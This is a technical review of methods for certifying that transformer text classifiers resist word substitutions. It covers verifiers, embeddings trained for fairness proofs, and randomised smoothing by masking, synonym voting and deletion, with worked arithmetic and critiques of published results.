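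Ataei further argues that the products, not the softmax, make certification hard. If each word's vector can vary within a box and the query varies too, finding the exact worst case for a single head is NP-hard with only two words. If the query is fixed, finding it takes only polynomial time, even with the softmax. In Liu and colleagues' fixed-radius test, the softmax bounds helped more than the product planes. This doesn't contradict Ataei's result, which concerns the difficulty of the exact problem, because the test compares two particular improvements on one small model.

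For text, the most interesting result in Ataei's paper is that the exact worst case is also easy to compute when each word has a list of permitted substitutes. Let hⱼ be the value of word j along the direction of interest. The head's output is a weighted average of these values, so it reaches a level r exactly when

Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)(hⱼ − r) ≥ 0.

Once the query is fixed, each term depends on only one word. A program can therefore choose the best substitute for each word separately and repeat this for every permitted query. For a text of 20 words with nine options each, this requires computing about 1,500 terms for each value of r, instead of checking 9²⁰ texts. The calculation uses only the vectors of actual words, so the result has no embedding gap. It applies directly only to the first layer, because in later layers every vector depends on all the words.

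### How large a model, and how many real words?

In *ANTONIO* (2023), Casadio and colleagues compared sizes to explain why they left the encoder out. BERT has around 110 million parameters, while αβ-CROWN could handle networks of a few hundred thousand nodes. Nodes are neurons and parameters are mostly the weights between them, so the two counts are not directly comparable, but there was still a real gap in size. Shi and colleagues had also left out BERT, which they considered too hard to verify tightly.

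Assuming the standard layout and leaving out the word embedding table, we can estimate from the layer sizes that Shi and colleagues' three-layer model has roughly 1.6 million weights, Liu and colleagues' TinyBERT 4.6 million, and their six-layer model 9.4 million. The six-layer model is the largest text transformer in these studies that a verifier has bounded as a whole. BERT has about 85 million weights on the same count, roughly nine times as many. GPT-2 small is also much larger than the six-layer model, but Ataei certified its heads one at a time, not the whole network.

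Even for these models, a larger certified radius may not reveal anything new about text. Shi and colleagues used balls around the vectors of one or two words, Liu and colleagues used a ball around the vector of one word, and Wei and colleagues used a cube around the embedding of a sentence. None of these regions is based on which words are acceptable substitutes. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such a ball may contain few meaningful words.

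By the same measure of distance that Liu and colleagues use, Shi and colleagues' radius for the three-layer Yelp model was about 2% of the distance to the nearest word that changes the label. If the proportion is similar for the newer models, a 3.6-fold improvement would raise it to only about 7%. A ball of that size could still contain harmless synonyms, but nobody has counted them.

Liu and colleagues suggest combining their verifier with the boxes of Casadio and colleagues, and linear bounds do make that easy. After all the substitutions, the verifier has a lower bound on the margin of the form

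c + λ₁ · x₁ + … + λₙ · xₙ,

with one term for each word. For a box, it takes the smallest value of each term over that word's box. For a list of substitutes, it can evaluate each term at the listed words and add up the smallest values. With 20 words and nine options each, 180 evaluations cover all 9²⁰ texts. Vectors between words would still affect the result, because the planes around each product and softmax have to hold over continuous ranges. Changing many words at once also widens those ranges from the first layer onwards, where single-word proofs have almost no slack.

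## Certificates for whole text classifiers

Most verifiers that work through self-attention prove robustness for a ball or cube around a word's vector, regardless of which words lie inside it. In *Language Models That Walk the Talk*, Chen, Ladner and colleagues (2026) instead train an embedding that puts related words very close together, then verify cubes large enough to contain those words while every word in the text varies at once. Randomised smoothing also certifies the label against changes to the words, but it treats the model as a black box and certifies only a majority vote over its answers to randomly altered texts. It works on much larger models, though the guarantee is statistical.

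### An embedding built for the proof

Chen and colleagues tested two tasks. In the first, a transformer reads a description of a person from the 1994 US census and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. The descriptions use template phrases such as "sex is female, marital status is Divorced", and the researchers aimed to prove that swapping gendered words can't change the prediction. In the second, the model detects toxic comments, and they aimed to prove that swapping one toxic word for another can't make it miss a toxic comment.

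The method has four steps:

1. Train a word embedding on pairs of words. For a pair at distance d, the loss is αd if the words are related and max(0, m − d) if they are not, so training pulls related words together and pushes unrelated ones at least m apart. In the census task, a related pair is a male and a female word, such as "king" and "queen".
2. Continue with the same loss on synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, so that the embedding also captures ordinary meanings.
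3. Freeze the embedding and train a transformer classifier on top of it.
4. For each sentence, find the largest ε for which the verifier can prove that the answer stays the same when every coordinate of every word moves by up to ε. Then compare it with δ, the largest coordinate difference between a word and any of its related words. If ε is at least δ, no combination of related words can change the answer.

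The verifier, CORA, represents the input cube as a zonotope with one direction per coordinate. It carries the zonotope through linear layers exactly but has to enlarge it at the other operations.

After the first two steps, no coordinate of "male" and "female" differs by more than about 0.0003, in an embedding whose coordinates run from −1.7 to 1.7. Chen and colleagues take the 50 nearest neighbours of each word as its related words, which gives δ = 0.0003. They then tried to certify 50 sentences per model:

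| Task | Transformer blocks | Accuracy (%) | Sentences certified (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary, gendered words | 8 | 88 | 90 |
| Salary, gendered words | 10 | 88 | 12 |
| Toxic comments | 3 | 95 | 50 |

Chen and colleagues describe the sentences as held out in one place and as drawn from the training set in another, so the models may have been trained on them.

The ten-block model is still small, with only eight numbers per word and two attention heads per block. Judging by the layer sizes, the eight-block model has roughly 4,000 weights outside its word table, about as many as the ReLU classifier in the safeNLP benchmark. Liu and colleagues' six-layer transformer has over 2,000 times as many, although only one word varied in their proofs.

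The certificates depend almost entirely on the embedding. When Chen and colleagues skipped the first two steps and trained the embedding together with the classifier, "male" and "female" were 0.758 apart, the nearest neighbours of "female" were words like "service" and "fishing", and they could not certify any sentence. Even with pre-training, the largest certified radius in the census task was 0.00095, about 800 times too small to cover a distance of 0.758.

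The classifier's training also affects how much can be certified. One experiment used a different embedding, chosen so that an ordinarily trained toxicity model had no certificates. Adding three synonym-swapped copies of each toxic comment to the training data raised the certified share to 44%, while accuracy stayed at 91%. Casadio and colleagues had found that this kind of augmentation lowered verifiability on their medical data, so the effect seems to vary with the task.

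In practice the method can't be used with an existing language model. The verification step would work on one, but the model's embedding would almost certainly keep related words too far apart, and replacing the embedding would mean retraining the layers above it. Chen and colleagues reuse BERT's vocabulary of word pieces but not BERT itself, which they considered too large to verify.

### What the certified words leave out

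The census descriptions also contain the words "Husband" and "Wife", which are about 0.0006 apart, twice the δ of 0.0003 that Chen and colleagues used. A certificate at that δ therefore doesn't cover replacing "Husband" with "Wife". By the radii they list for each sentence, 39 of the 50 would pass at 0.0006, which would lower the eight-block model's score from 90% to 78%.

A verifier wasn't needed here. The sex and relationship fields each hold one word, so with 50 alternatives to each original word, running the small network on all 2,601 combinations would give an exact answer for that sentence. Testing substitutions directly would also help explain the ten-block model's 12% result. Chen and colleagues can't tell whether that model is unfair or the bounds are too loose, but changing "male" to "female" in the 44 uncertified sentences would be a good first test.

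The certificate is also a weak form of fairness, because a model that never sees gendered words passes the test trivially. Chen and colleagues themselves argue that deleting gender from the data isn't enough, since a model can infer it from features such as occupation. They also report that leaving gender out lowered the eight-block model's accuracy from 88% to 82%, and conclude that gender can play a legitimate role in the prediction. But swapping "male" and "female" provably doesn't change the prediction in 90% of the sentences they checked. For that word alone to account for the six points, it would have to correct the prediction in more than half of the other 10%, which seems unlikely.

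For toxic comments, the related words are poorly chosen. The 50 nearest neighbours of one insult include "shy", "pick" and "mother", several punctuation marks and the marker that pads short texts. Every certified cube is large enough to contain all of them. If that insult is the only offensive word in a comment, replacing it with "shy" probably makes the comment harmless, but the certificate guarantees that the model will still flag it as toxic.

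### A vote over masked copies

Randomised smoothing needs neither a specially built embedding nor bounds through attention. Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hide most of the words in a text at random, run the classifier on the rest, repeat this many times, and return the most common label.

Someone who changes a few words can affect only the copies in which at least one changed word is visible. All other copies look exactly as they would have without the attack. If the text has h words, of which k stay visible and d have changed, the unaffected share is

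C(h − d, k) / C(h, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

A text of 20 words with two left visible has 190 possible copies. If three words change, 136 of the copies (0.716) show none of them, so the attack can change at most 0.284 of the votes. If the top class had at least 0.80 of the votes before the attack, it keeps at least 0.516, which is still a majority, so the label is certified. If four words change, only 120 copies are unaffected, the guaranteed share falls to 0.432, and the label is not certified.

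The argument depends only on the network's votes, so attention, depth and size don't loosen the certificate. It has no embedding gap, because every altered input is a text. It also needs no list of substitutes, so it covers typing errors and words that nobody anticipated.

Longer texts have too many possible copies to classify them all, so the vote shares must be estimated. Zeng and colleagues draw 1,000 copies to pick the label and 5,000 more to compute a 95% confidence lower bound on its share. For a lower bound of 0.80, about 81% of the 5,000 copies must receive that label.

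They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT, on masked text. The table gives the number of word changes against which they could certify at least half of 1,000 test texts, counting misclassified texts as failures.

| Words masked (%) | AG News accuracy (%) | AG News, words certified | SST-2 accuracy (%) | SST-2, words certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 96.2 | 1 | 91.2 | 1 |
| 70 | 94.5 | 2 | 83.3 | 2 |
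| 80 | 92.0 | 3 | 81.4 | 2 |
| 90 | 91.1 | 5 | 49.6 | none |

Masking more words allows larger certificates but gives the classifier less text to use. The topic of a news story is still clear when 90% of its words are masked. But the sentiment of a short sentence may depend on one word, such as "love", and that word is missing from most of the masked copies once the masking rate passes 50%.

The masking rate also limits how many word changes can be certified. An average AG News story has about 38 words, so masking 90% of them leaves four visible. If six words were changed, only 49% of the masked copies would show none of the changed words, so even a unanimous vote couldn't certify more than five changes. The median in the table has already reached that limit.

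Like a box around rewordings, a certificate can also cover changes that reverse the right answer, such as replacing "love" with "hate". Zeng and colleagues exclude such changes from their definition of an attack, but the voting procedure does not distinguish them from changes that leave the right answer the same.

### A shortcut in the published radii

The figures in the table come from a tighter bound than the one in the worked example. Zeng and colleagues multiply the affected share by β, the probability that a copy showing at least one changed position votes for the top class on the original text. They average β over random choices of positions, find that the average nearly equals the top class's overall share of the votes, and use that share instead.

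In the 20-word example, this replaces 0.368 with 0.80 × 0.368 when four words change. The top class then keeps 0.505 of the votes, so the text counts as certified. But an attacker can choose which words to change. Suppose the top class wins all 70 copies that show any of four particular words and 82 of the other 120, for 152 of 190 votes, or 0.80. Changing those four words could turn all 70 votes and leave the top class with 82, or 0.432, so the label can flip even though the text was certified.

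Setting β to 1, as in the worked example, is always safe. *CERT-ED*, which certifies edit distance by deleting words at random, also gives results for Zeng and colleagues' method on AG News. With 80% of the words masked, *CERT-ED* reports a median of two certified words instead of three. The shortcut may explain the difference, but the two groups also trained their models separately.

Zeng and colleagues also attacked their smoothed model. On AG News, TextFooler, a program that searches for damaging synonyms, cut accuracy to 15.8% for ordinary RoBERTa but only to 55.1% for the smoothed model with majority voting. With averaged classifier scores instead of vote counts, the smoothed model's accuracy fell to 42.7%. TextFooler uses small changes in the scores to guide its search, and vote counts hide many of those changes, so part of the gain from voting probably comes from hindering the search.

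### Voting over synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) had applied smoothing to text earlier, against an attacker who may replace every word, but only with listed synonyms. It replaces each word at random with one from a set of up to 100 similar words. If an attacker changes "great" to "superb", SAFER draws from the set for "superb" instead, so the vote can shift only to the extent that the two sets differ.

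If the sets share 95 of their 100 words, the overlap is 0.95. Overlaps multiply, so three such changes give an overlap of 0.857, and each class's share of the votes can move by at most 0.143. The top class may lose that much and the runner-up may gain as much, so a certificate requires a lead of about 0.29.

This condition seems far too strict for a whole review. Two different sets of 100 words share at most 99, and 0.99 to the 69th power is below 0.5, at which point no lead is large enough to certify the text. So a certified text can contain at most 68 words that might move to a different set, while IMDB reviews average about 230 words.

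The certificates are possible because of how Ye and colleagues build the sets. They follow chains of synonyms, and if the resulting group has at most 100 words, every word gets the whole group as its set. Swapping words within the group doesn't affect the vote, because they all have the same set. Most words in a certified review of average length must either belong to such a group or have no synonyms. This is close to giving synonyms a single vector, which would have merged "good" with "terrible" under Jia and colleagues' lists. The limit of 100 words keeps the largest groups from being merged this way.

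On IMDB, a convolutional network reached a certified accuracy of 81.16%, against 79.74% for Jia and colleagues' interval method in the same setup. The main advantage is that the base model can be larger. With BERT, certified accuracy rose to 87.35%. An ordinary BERT scored 91% on unaltered reviews and 20.1% under attack. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, certified accuracy was only 24.92%, against 14.00% for intervals.

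The results depend heavily on the size of the sets. On IMDB with the convolutional network, sets of 20 words gave only 65.58% certified accuracy because the sets overlapped too little. Sets of up to 1,000 words distorted the text so much that accuracy on unaltered reviews fell to 67.54%.

### Insertions and deletions

Neither kind of certificate covers the insertion of even a single word, and neither do boxes around synonyms. *Text-CRS* (2023) extends smoothing to other word-level operations, including insertion and deletion, but according to *CERT-ED*, each certificate covers only one type of operation. *CERT-ED* also reports that these certificates, when converted to edit distance, cover no edits for texts longer than two words. However, *CERT-ED* is a competing method, and a developer who worries about only one type of change may not need a certificate for all of them.

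*CERT-ED* deletes each word with a fixed probability p. If r words have changed, all of them disappear from a copy with probability pʳ, and the certificate requires the top class to lead by at least 2(1 − pʳ). At p = 0.9, five edits require a lead of 0.82 and six require 0.94. Seven would require a lead above 1, which is impossible, so seven edits can't be certified however long the text is. The table compares *CERT-ED* with random masking, using RoBERTa as the base model for both.

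| Dataset | Accuracy without smoothing (%) | Masking, accuracy (%) | Masking, median radius | Deletion, accuracy (%) | Deletion, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 94.84 | 93.91 | 2 | 93.33 | 2 |
| IMDB | 93.47 | 86.87 | 2 | 88.26 | 2 |
| Spam emails | 98.02 | 97.65 | 6 | 97.81 | 6 |
| Unreliable news (LUN) | 99.16 | 97.91 | 6 | 98.28 | 6 |
| Satirical news | 94.22 | 90.10 | 7 | 92.07 | 8 |

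At equal radii, deletion gives the stronger guarantee because its certificates also cover insertions and deletions. The radii for spam and unreliable news reach six, the maximum possible at a deletion rate of p = 0.9. This is probably why the adjustable deletion rate in *AdaptDel* helps most on long texts, which can lose a larger share of their words and stay readable.

### What the vote costs

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier's vote, so a developer who certifies that classifier and then deploys plain BERT has no guarantee. With Zeng and colleagues' settings, each prediction takes 1,000 model calls and each certificate another 5,000. At one second per call, a language model would need 100 minutes to classify and certify one text, unless the calls run in parallel. Transformer verifiers can also be slow, but the model they certify still runs only once per text when in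 use.

Each certificate also has some chance of being wrong, at most 5% in Zeng and colleagues' experiments and 1% in Ye and colleagues'. This is the least serious drawback because it is easy to reduce. In the earlier example, raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% increases the share of the 5,000 copies that must agree from 81% to just under 82%.

A less obvious error arises in deployment, because the guarantee covers the exact vote over all possible copies, while the deployed system samples only some of them. If an attack reduces the top class's true share to 0.516, as the first certificate in the worked example allows, the class will fall below half in about one in six samples of 1,000 copies.

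### Smoothing for larger models

Recent work tries to make smoothing practical for newer models. *MaskPure* (2024) has a language model fill in the masked words before classification. On AG News, its best median was two certified words, at a masking rate of 60%. *MaskPure* presents this low rate as a gain in efficiency, but Zeng and colleagues also certified two words at 60%, with an accuracy of 95.7% compared with *MaskPure*'s 94.0%. *MaskPure* notes that the comparison isn't entirely fair.

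*RobustMask* (2025) extended random masking to models that rank search results, where an attacker edits a document to change its position. *CluCERT* (2025) aims to certify large language models by masking words and replacing them with similar ones. Its smoothed model outputs one of a fixed set of labels, so the certificate covers a language model used as a classifier, not the text it generates.

*Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to generated answers by adding a classifier that sorts each answer into categories such as harmful and harmless. The vote is then over the categories. The theory requires a known limit on how often that classifier is wrong, and establishing that limit may be the hardest part for open-ended answers.

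Seferis and colleagues also argue that a hundredth or even a thousandth of the usual number of samples can be enough, with little loss in the certified radius. The arithmetic of random masking supports at least the claim about a hundredth. If 60 masked copies of a text all get the same label, the lower bound on the probability of that label is already 0.951 at 95% confidence. For a 38-word story with four words visible in each copy, that certifies the label against changes to any five words, the most that any number of copies could certify at that masking rate.
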